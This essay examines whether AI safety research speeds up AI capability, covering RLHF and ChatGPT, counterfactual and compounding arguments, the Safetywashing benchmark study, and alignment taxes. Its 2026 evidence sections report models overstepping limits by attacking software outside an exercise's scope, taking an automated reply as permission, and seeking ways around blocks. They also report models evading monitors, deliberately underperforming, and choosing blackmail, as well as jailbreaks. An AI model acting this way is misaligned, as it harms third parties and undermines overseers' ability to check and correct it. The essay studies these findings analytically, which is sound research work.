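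Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google. He guessed that this total varies by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation depends on how well products do. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT is 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%. They no longer disagreed about the $10 billion, but they still disagreed about how much it sped up AI development.

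| Source of the estimate | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he expected the new money to go to people aiming directly at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what skilled people can. He guessed that a dollar spent that way counts three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

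Only the last two rows estimate the same thing, and those estimates differ less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Estimating RLHF's effect from ChatGPT's requires knowing how much of ChatGPT's success imitation learning could not have produced. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more, which would make it responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which implies a share close to zero. Habryka correctly identified this as the likely main source of their disagreement.

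Some evidence arrived within weeks, when Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the best available substitute for RLHF had produced a product nobody could sell. But Sydney also repeated itself badly, which earlier models trained by imitation had not done, so Microsoft may have trained it poorly. It could also search the web, which let users plant text for it to find. Sydney therefore does not show how good a well-made chatbot without RLHF would have been. Its behavior does show that modest differences on ordinary test questions, like those in Christiano's comparisons, may be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

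Other critics said that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid whatever looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that developers who lacked it would use some other superficial fix. He was more troubled that most follow-up work, such as debate, had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected this work to produce useful results with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suited small models. This point seems to me more damaging than the number of weeks, because it reduces the benefit that was supposed to justify making AI more capable.

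### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano's estimate depends on what would have happened if he had done something else. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the London AI safety company Conjecture, attacks this reasoning. Conjecture argues that before ChatGPT, there were few researchers at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one person might have gone unused for years. Because progress compounds, a small early gain can have large effects later. And if every safety researcher excuses a small acceleration by saying that somebody else would have caused it, the accelerations add up. Conjecture also points out that people can gain money and prestige by arguing for capability work, and wants such arguments to meet a much higher standard than plausibility.

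Rohin Shah, who had since worked at DeepMind, objected to the claim about compounding. Conjecture had drawn an exponential curve with a "small" early increase, and Shah noticed that the increase was equal to between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe. Suppose that capability really does grow exponentially:

C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

If capability grows exponentially at rate k, a one-off gain of a fraction ε brings every later level forward by ln(1 + ε)/k. If capability doubles every year, a 5% gain saves about 26 days, whether it comes now or in ten years. Compounding makes the gain larger in absolute terms, but the rest of capability grows by the same factor. Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20% a year would be worth far more after a decade. (It would be about $12 billion.) Shah asked why a discovery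 made ten years later, in a much bigger industry, should attract only the same $2 billion.

Shah is right about exponential growth. Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with capability, as it might if AI systems did more of the research. In the simplest version, dC/dt = kC², a gain of ε now divides the remaining time by 1 + ε. A 5% gain would save about eleven months with twenty years to go, but only five weeks with two years to go. So early accelerations can matter more than late ones, but only if progress accelerates itself more strongly than in the curve Conjecture drew.

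Habryka found a different weakness in the counterfactual defence, which is that some people contradict themselves when they use it. People who worked on RLHF had told him that their work mattered because nobody else might have done it, and also that it did no harm because somebody else would have. Christiano's position avoids this contradiction, because he always expected someone to develop RLHF and thought that doing it sooner would let safety researchers start sooner on the next problem. But developing RLHF sooner also helps companies sell chatbots sooner, and it helps safety less if the next problem can't be studied until models are larger.

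### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers study how a network produces its answers, and what they learn can suggest a better network. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Later that year, a group based at Stanford used a small task modelled on this behaviour to study state-space models, a type of network that needs less computation to process long texts than the usual type, the transformer. State-space models did worse than transformers because they had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. The group designed a new component, H3, to do both, and it closed most of the gap in small language models.

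One participant in a 2023 forum discussion cited H3 as a sign that interpretability would speed up AI by inspiring better designs. An opponent replied that he could not name any state-of-the-art model that interpretability research had improved. Both could be right, since H3 was a small research model. It influenced the design of Mamba, a later network that several companies have built into their products, but engineers already had reason to pursue this line of work to cut costs.

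Christiano expected the effect to be often small but far from zero, especially for work that really explains what models are doing. That seems right, and the effect should grow as the field succeeds, because a researcher who can find the part of a network that causes a dangerous behavior can probably also find the part that causes bad arithmetic.

### Measurements that attract money

METR publishes its time horizons so that people can anticipate dangerous abilities, but investors use them too. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, collects some of the most influential uses of the time-horizon graph. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called long tasks the exponential curve to bet on. They extrapolated the trend to agents that reliably do a day's expert work by 2028 and a year's by 2034. An article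 in *The Atlantic* used the graph as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble. The essayist concludes that investors and AI companies currently get more use out of such measurements than the public does, and reports being less proud of having worked on them.

The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, which holds that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Carver Mead, who named the law, said in 1992 that it did not feel like a physical law to people working on chips, because it depended on human activity and vision. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with the curve. A graph of AI time horizons could become self-fulfilling in the same way. One forum user had complained that time horizons were about the last measure laboratories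 should compete on, since the measure rewards long independent work on the kinds of tasks that go into building AI.

A commenter replied that METR first published the graph in March 2025, too late to influence the earlier models on it, and that progress follows from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. The point about dates is correct but applies only to the older models. Scaling laws describe what a company gets for its money but do not determine how much it will spend. In another discussion, a METR employee, speaking personally, made a better defence, saying that it is hard to draw attention to such a measure during a period of hype without adding to the hype. The employee still considered the project's overall effect highly positive. The essayist concedes that governments seem to learn from the graph as well.

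Nobody has shown how much investment the graph caused. *How to game the METR plot*, posted in December 2025, suggests, based on anecdotes, that it influenced large decisions, but acknowledges that its author has never been in the boardrooms. Investors who quote a graph may have already decided to invest. Even so, the essay offers a reasonable way to choose what to measure. Testing how easily people can monitor a model pushes developers to make models easier to monitor, which testing general capability does not do. The essay calls for more tests of how easily models can be monitored and counts much of METR's other work as good in this respect.

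### The safety team that scaled up language models

In the largest documented case, researchers set out to improve capability and thought this would help safety. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei said that the whole reason for scaling up OpenAI's language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah added that the work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, and that the team believed forecasting AI trends would help get both the team and safety taken seriously. Amodei agreed. The scaling work produced GPT-3, and several of the people behind it later left to found Anthropic.

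This is the founders' own account, given years afterwards. Habryka traced RLHF's harm through ChatGPT, but if Amodei's account is right, RLHF had already influenced events by giving a safety team a reason to build larger models. Christiano says there is a better argument against his circle than RLHF, which is that they helped train language models, especially GPT-3. He thinks the AI field had for years put too much effort into clever ideas and too little into simply training bigger networks, and that people who cared about safety corrected that mistake sooner than others would have.

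It is hard to say how much sooner. Conjecture thinks GPT-2 and GPT-3 settled the direction of the field, which could otherwise have gone towards smaller, specialised systems. Christiano thinks technology depends more on fundamentals than on particular people. The transformer was public and computing was getting cheaper, so somebody would surely have trained a very large language model eventually. But even a year's delay would be far longer than any of the estimates for ChatGPT.

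People still move from safety work to capability research, and safety organisations that recruit talented newcomers need to take this into account. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, predicted in 2021 that the safety researchers of the time would speed up AI progress quite a bit. Some now argue that a new recruit matters less than one did then, because few people took AGI seriously in 2021 and almost everyone at a leading laboratory does now. One critic replies that most of those converts are following fashion, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI are still rare and may provide the ideas that others build.

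### An estimate for the whole field

In the same discussion where H3 came up, Christiano estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about capability externalities, together they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capability might add only about 3%, because they would crowd into the same problems and because progress also depends on compute. Safety researchers should add less, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

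One can test this by working out what it assumes. If 10% more researchers yield 3% more progress, then the pace of progress grows roughly as the number of researchers to the power 0.31. Let B be the amount by which a safety researcher advances capability, as a share of what the same person would achieve by working on capability directly. The pace then rises by a factor of:

(1 + 0.1B)^0.31

Safety research adds 0.3% to the pace of capability progress when B is 0.1, and less than 1% until B reaches about a third. It adds 3% when B is 1 and about 24% when B is 10.

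A comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also uses B, multiplying it by two other quantities to compare the harms of safety research with its benefits. A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers, between 1% and 10%. C is the harm of advancing capability by a month divided by the good of advancing safety by a month, which the commenter guesses is 10. The harm from externalities, as a share of the good that safety research does, is then A × B × C. If B is 10%, the harm is between 1% and 10% of the benefit. The commenter's own figure is nearer 1%, because research is only one of several things that speed AI up. But the commenter thinks many people in the safety community would put B at about 1, or even 10 for good alignment work. If B is 10, the harm is between one and ten times the benefit.

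The forum estimate is sound if B is small, but nobody has measured B. I suspect an average hides the important cases, because most safety papers have probably added nothing to capability, while one or two projects may account for nearly all of the effect. Christiano called his figure a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. His figure leaves out deliberate capability work by people who care about safety, which he considers a much more plausible source of acceleration. As one critic noted, any such estimate will be far too low if it leaves out the founding of AI companies. The figure of under 1% is believable for an ordinary research project, but it does not describe the field's actual record.

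### Testing one method at a time

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring this side effect. A researcher with a new safety method first measures how much it advances its safety goal, then how it affects general capability, using stand-ins such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs to classify) or scores in Atari games. She can claim to have made AI safer only if safety has improved relative to capability.

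Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice inputs unlike those in its training data. Among ordinary ImageNet models, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. Suppose detection rises by one point for every point of accuracy. A method that adds three points to both then improves detection no more than any other method that raises accuracy by the same amount. But if a method adds three points of detection without raising accuracy, developers get an improvement that general progress in accuracy would not have given them. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that such gains are possible, and they advise cautious researchers to prefer methods that barely affect general capability.

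The test can also separate the parts of a vague goal. Making a model more truthful may mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest about what it believes. Greater accuracy is clearly a capability, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. Training on user preferences raises a similar problem, because users prefer smarter models. They also respond to the argument that researchers need more capable systems to study. Many neglected safety problems don't require such systems, they say, and the rest of the field will produce them in time.

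Christiano thinks that a ratio is the wrong thing to maximise. A project that yields one unit of safety and no capability has a perfect ratio, but he would rather have ten units of safety and one of capability. He would instead subtract the harm from the benefit:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

The bigger project is better as long as X, the harm done by one unit of acceleration, is below 9. Christiano also argued that few useful safety methods would pass a strict test. Companies hesitate to deploy systems that are unreliable or confidently say false things, so fixing either problem makes AI more valuable.

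A defender of the strict standard answered that commercial value and general capability are different. For example, training a model to resist inputs designed to fool it lowers its accuracy on ImageNet. The defender accepted that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers should follow a simpler rule and avoid capability gains, because people under commercial pressure can talk themselves into believing that almost any capability work will help safety later.

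This is a good reason to run the test, which takes little effort and helps in choosing between two otherwise similar methods. But the test would have missed most of the cases described here. The first RLHF experiments would probably have passed it, because an agent that learned Atari games from human comparisons generally did no better than one that learned from the game's own score. The commercial value appeared years later, in language models. METR's graph doesn't make any model more accurate, and no benchmark measures the effect of a researcher leaving to start a company.

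### Nielsen's objection to alignment work

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, argued more broadly in 2025 that the main danger from superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, is the power it would give to whoever has it. It might uncover cheap ways to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus, and somebody would eventually use one. An aligned system could refuse to help, but people can build systems that don't refuse, or modify existing ones. In one study he cites, removing the safeguards from an openly available model cost a few hundred dollars. He also argues that alignment research brings advanced AI closer by making it easier to sell. Companies therefore already have a reason to pay for this research, but nobody pays enough for the laws and institutions that would keep dangerous technologies from spreading,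 so he thinks even successful alignment work can do harm.

Replies on LessWrong questioned whether the two dangers can be separated so clearly. AI systems controlling robots and infrastructure could cut people off from basic necessities without inventing a new weapon, and only alignment or control would prevent that. One commenter suggested aligning systems to a rule against developing technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. Another argued that Nielsen's preferred defences offer only temporary protection, whereas an aligned superintelligence might provide lasting protection.

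The suggested rule works only if nearly every powerful system follows it, and Nielsen argues that some will not. His argument is also incomplete, because he doesn't estimate how much alignment research speeds up AI, and his conclusion depends on that as much as on how easily dangerous knowledge spreads. Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it makes the taxes people do pay more harmful than necessary.

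### Withholding results

Researchers who worry about externalities can also do the work and keep the results private. Conjecture has an infohazard policy, which covers information that could do harm if it spread, and believes that secrecy has slowed AI progress before. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to Conjecture, a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, knew of the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training models to use it.

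A commenter doubted nearly all of this, arguing that people inside the laboratories had often discussed the idea, that it was an obvious thing to try on a mathematics problem, and that it became popular when models grew large enough to benefit. If so, the delay would have had almost no effect on progress. The same commenter asked in 2023 what significant gain had ever come from training models to reason in steps. Since then, reasoning models trained to do this have produced the jump that Epoch AI found. Conjecture was right that the technique mattered, but if the laboratories already had the idea, silence outside them would have done little to delay it.

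Secrecy also hinders safety work, because other researchers can't check a result they haven't seen and developers can't use it to fix their own models. An alternative is to publish the research but hold back the product. Christiano gives the example of Anthropic, which trained an assistant much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out and used it for research without publicity, although a public demonstration would have helped it raise money. He thinks critics should object to companies stirring up excitement for their own advantage, rather than to safety research that improves a product. Holding the assistant back did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and Anthropic began selling its own assistant in March 2023, less than four months later.

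## Whether more capable models are safer

People who count capability gains as a drawback of safety research assume that a more capable model is more dangerous, or at least no safer. If capability made models safer, much of this side effect would be welcome. Capability does improve safety in one way, because a model that understands its instructions makes fewer mistakes. But as Critch and Krueger point out, it also lets a system with bad aims or a bad user do more damage.

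### Fewer accidents and worse misuse

The traveller whose agent confused two cities called San José would have been better off with an agent that knew more geography. To measure this kind of improvement, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow the "nines" that engineers use for reliability:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

An agent that books the right flight 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that does so 99% of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts accidents tenfold, as long as people give the agent the same number of tasks. If they give it ten times as many, the number of accidents stays the same. If they also trust it with more important tasks, the total harm goes up.

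Some people go further and expect smarter AI systems to be more moral. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list this among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable. Its supporters point out that more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, and they expect capable AI systems to find alliances with humans useful. Critics reply, making the same distinction as Christiano between competence and motive, that someone can understand another person's distress without wanting to relieve it, as a sociopath can.

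Hendrycks and Mazeika argue the opposite. They say that there are often incentives to deceive, and that a smarter agent is more likely to deceive successfully. A single measure of "safety" could therefore hide opposite trends in accidents and deliberate misbehaviour.

### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to settle such arguments with data. Most of the team were at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. By 2024, researchers had published many benchmarks meant to measure safety, and the team checked how well a model's general capability predicted its score on each. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

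They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put these in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

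They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one. Each model can be pictured as a point in a space with 12 dimensions, one per benchmark. The analysis finds the straight line through the middle of the cloud along which the points are most spread out. The direction of that line supplies a weight w for each benchmark, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results:

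Capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ

If there were only two benchmarks, and scores on them tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model that was 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 above on the other would score 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4. With all 12 benchmarks, the line accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

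Finally, the team ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which, when there are no ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models are ranked from 1 for the least capable to 5 for the most capable, and their ranks for truthfulness, in the same order, are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Only two neighbours are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Truthfulness ranks of 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4 would give a correlation of 0, so capability would not help predict truthfulness. Ranks of 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1 would give −0.8, meaning the more capable models tended to be less truthful.

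Because the formula uses only ranks, a correlation of 0.9 could come from models whose scores run from 20% to 90% or only from 50% to 51%. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at how steeply the scores rose. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at about 0.8. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

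### Which safety scores rose with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to correlate highly with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
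| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting machine-generated text that defeats refusals | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacking knowledge that is useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

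The first four rows support the claim about accidents. More capable models did better on tests of knowledge, including knowledge of what people consider wrong, and repeated fewer falsehoods. But they were also more likely to flatter users and to break ethical rules in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this of any benchmark without measuring it.

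The WMDP result is close to true by definition. The benchmark is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so a model that knows more will do worse unless its developer has deliberately removed the dangerous knowledge. The negative result for GCG is weak because, with 26 models, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation stronger than about 0.4, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The figures for sycophancy and ethical violations are harder to attribute to chance. The team counts the MACHIAVELLI result as a low correlation, which suits a study looking for disguised capability tests, but for safety, −0.53 is a fairly strong relationship in the wrong direction.

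Much also depends on how researchers measure a property. Calibration, for example, hardly correlated with accuracy on one measure (0.20) and correlated almost perfectly on another, the Brier score (0.96). The Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first measures calibration error, and the second is lower when a model's accuracy at each confidence level is closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is 0 for each. The second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the first model scores better only because it is right more often. A company could improve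 its Brier score by training a larger model and then announce that its models had become better calibrated, even if their calibration had not changed.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has a similar problem. Models' scores correlate weakly and negatively with capability (−0.37) on questions whose text leaves the answer open, but strongly (0.77) on questions whose text contains the answer, which mostly test reading comprehension. The benchmark's creators included the second kind only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on it as a measure of safety.

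### Objections to the study

A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine harms fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where researchers should put their effort. They argue that if larger models will become more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse. This advice is sensible only if scale fixes the problem well enough and soon enough. A correlation of 0.81 means that more capable models tend to rank higher on truthfulness, but the best of them may still be too unreliable for the job.

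Ren and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research. They show that two popular benchmarks of human preference mostly track capability. But many alignment researchers worry about a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation and pursues the wrong goal in an unusual situation, which those benchmarks were unlikely to detect. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks would miss such cases. This is a good reason to build better benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether the theory is a useful guide.

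Researchers can avoid the whole problem by testing a single model before and after applying a safety method to it, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier test does. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite work on corrupted images, where the first safety measures controlled for capability and later ones did not.

A more basic objection is that a correlation across models does not show how capability affects any one model. Developers with the money to train a highly capable model may also spend more on safety training. The study found equally strong correlations with training compute, but this doesn't answer the objection, because developers who buy more compute differ in other ways too.

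In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 41 models from 12 organisations, using two tests of knowledge to measure capability. Among models from the same organisation, the relationship between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability differed in safety depending on who had built them. These estimates are rough because the study included only a few models from each organisation, but they suggest that a developer's choices affect safety at least as much as capability does.

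Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 study exactly with newer models, though Wang and colleagues come fairly close. In their first group of 21 models, released in 2024 and 2025, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. When the researchers added 19 more models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the relationship had really changed. An earlier correlation had already disappeared when they tested more models. Among their first seven, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

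*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose unsafe actions when they work as agents, found a similarly weak relationship between general capability and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had analysed the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment. The fact that one group used it to measure capability and the other treated it as a measure of alignment is good evidence for Ren and colleagues' complaint about muddled measures.

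Safety may not be a single property that rises or falls as a whole. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the 2024 data and examined how the benchmarks that did not track capability related to each other. Apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals), many were almost unrelated.

Benchmarks can also fail to measure a model's willingness to do harm. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models tested, had the safest score. It may have refused more often than the others or just been less competent, and the score does not distinguish the two. As models become more capable, their safety scores on a test like this can get worse even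 if their willingness to do harm stays the same.

### Evidence from models released in 2026

At the end of 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the advanced models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. AISI's testers had once needed only minutes to find a prompt that got past all of a model's safeguards, but by then they needed several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system.

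The newer evidence is mixed, even for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes Astra as both more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work, Astra caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When Astra met a warning or a blocked resource, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but it caught Astra searching for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

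OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes it made throughout Astra's training, from the mix of data in pretraining to the grading in reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show that capability made Astra safer. An equally capable model trained without those changes might have behaved worse than Sol. As with the booking agent, the total number of serious flags also depends on the number of tasks, and it would go up if OpenAI's staff gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as they gave Sol.

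AISI's own tests, by contrast, found more unsafe behavior in newer models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results of simulated security exercises. The older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

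Part of this increase may come from skill, because a model has to be good at attacking software to finish an attack. GPT-5.5's clean record could therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as restraint. The wording of the task also matters a lot. In AISI tests reported in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis from coding tasks that its models are too eager to finish and tend to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

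Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Shah had hoped that well-motivated systems would check with people before doing anything drastic, but checking doesn't protect anyone if the system goes ahead without a real answer.

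AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. But agents have also taken unsanctioned actions outside simulations. In another set of cybersecurity tests, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions over 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two over 35 runs.

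Greater capability also makes good behaviour harder to verify. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra wrote less of this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could also do more without writing any reasoning, and it had more control over what it wrote. It sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though partly because Astra hid stolen data more clumsily.

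Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of its reasoning samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI tried to allow for this problem in its coding simulation by excluding every task where Astra or Sol had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That counts in Astra's favour, but the check can catch only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less than its predecessor.

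The evidence on misuse is clearer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker could do after bypassing those safeguards. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, which should stop most of its users from bypassing the safeguards. That resistance would not help if anyone could download and modify an equally capable model, which is the situation Nielsen fears.

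## What safety measures cost in performance

The safeguards that AISI disabled for its network test would also have hindered a security engineer with a good reason to ask for help. Safeguards use computing power, turn away some honest users and take time to build. These burdens make up the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is measured against the best unsafe system the developer could have offered instead. In an AI Alignment Forum entry on the term, markovial and Dakara count developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroyed all its performance, people would have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. The two writers expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

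### One-off costs and costs on every use

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when ChatGPT was new, distinguishes development costs, delay and lost performance. Development costs, such as researchers' time and payments to the people who rate outputs, arise once, and a company can spread them over all its users. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The delay shrank from about nine months for aligning GPT-3 to about three for a good later model, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike warned that such savings won't last, since at some point more capable models will need different techniques.

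Lost performance affects every use of the model. Leike suggests measuring it as a tax, equal to the extra compute the aligned model needs to do as well as the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, the average task takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the compute, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40%, because he counts the first attempt as extra.) This converts the loss into money, but it works only if more attempts can recover the lost skill. They don't help when the model refuses a request every time.

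Christiano's scheme offers two responses to the tax, lowering it through research or making developers willing to accept it. In a comment on Christiano's talk, Shah pointed out that the tax in this scheme applies only to alignment, not to competence, which customers already pay for. He also thought that better coordination would often both make the tax easier to accept and help society cope with AI's effects.

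### When a company would drop a safeguard

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant. Each task costs $1.00 to run and sells for $1.50. A safety filter adds 10% to the running cost and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate tasks, which still cost money to process but earn nothing. If c is the running cost, p the price, s the added share of cost and f the share of tasks refused, then:

Cost of the filter per task = s × c + f × p = 0.10 × $1.00 + 0.03 × $1.50 = $0.145

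The filter adds only 10% to running costs, but profit falls 29%, from 50 cents a task to 35.5 cents. A rival without the filter could charge about $1.36 and make the same profit per task. Its customers would pay nearly 10% less and get fewer refusals.

A company that cares only about money will keep the filter if it prevents losses of more than 14.5 cents a task. If the filter prevents one serious incident in every ten million tasks, and each incident would cost the company $1 million in compensation and lost business, it saves the company only 10 cents a task, so the company drops it. But if each incident does $5 million of harm in total, the filter is worth 50 cents a task to society. The company would keep the filter if a law made it pay more than $1.45 million per incident, or if research halved the filter's cost.

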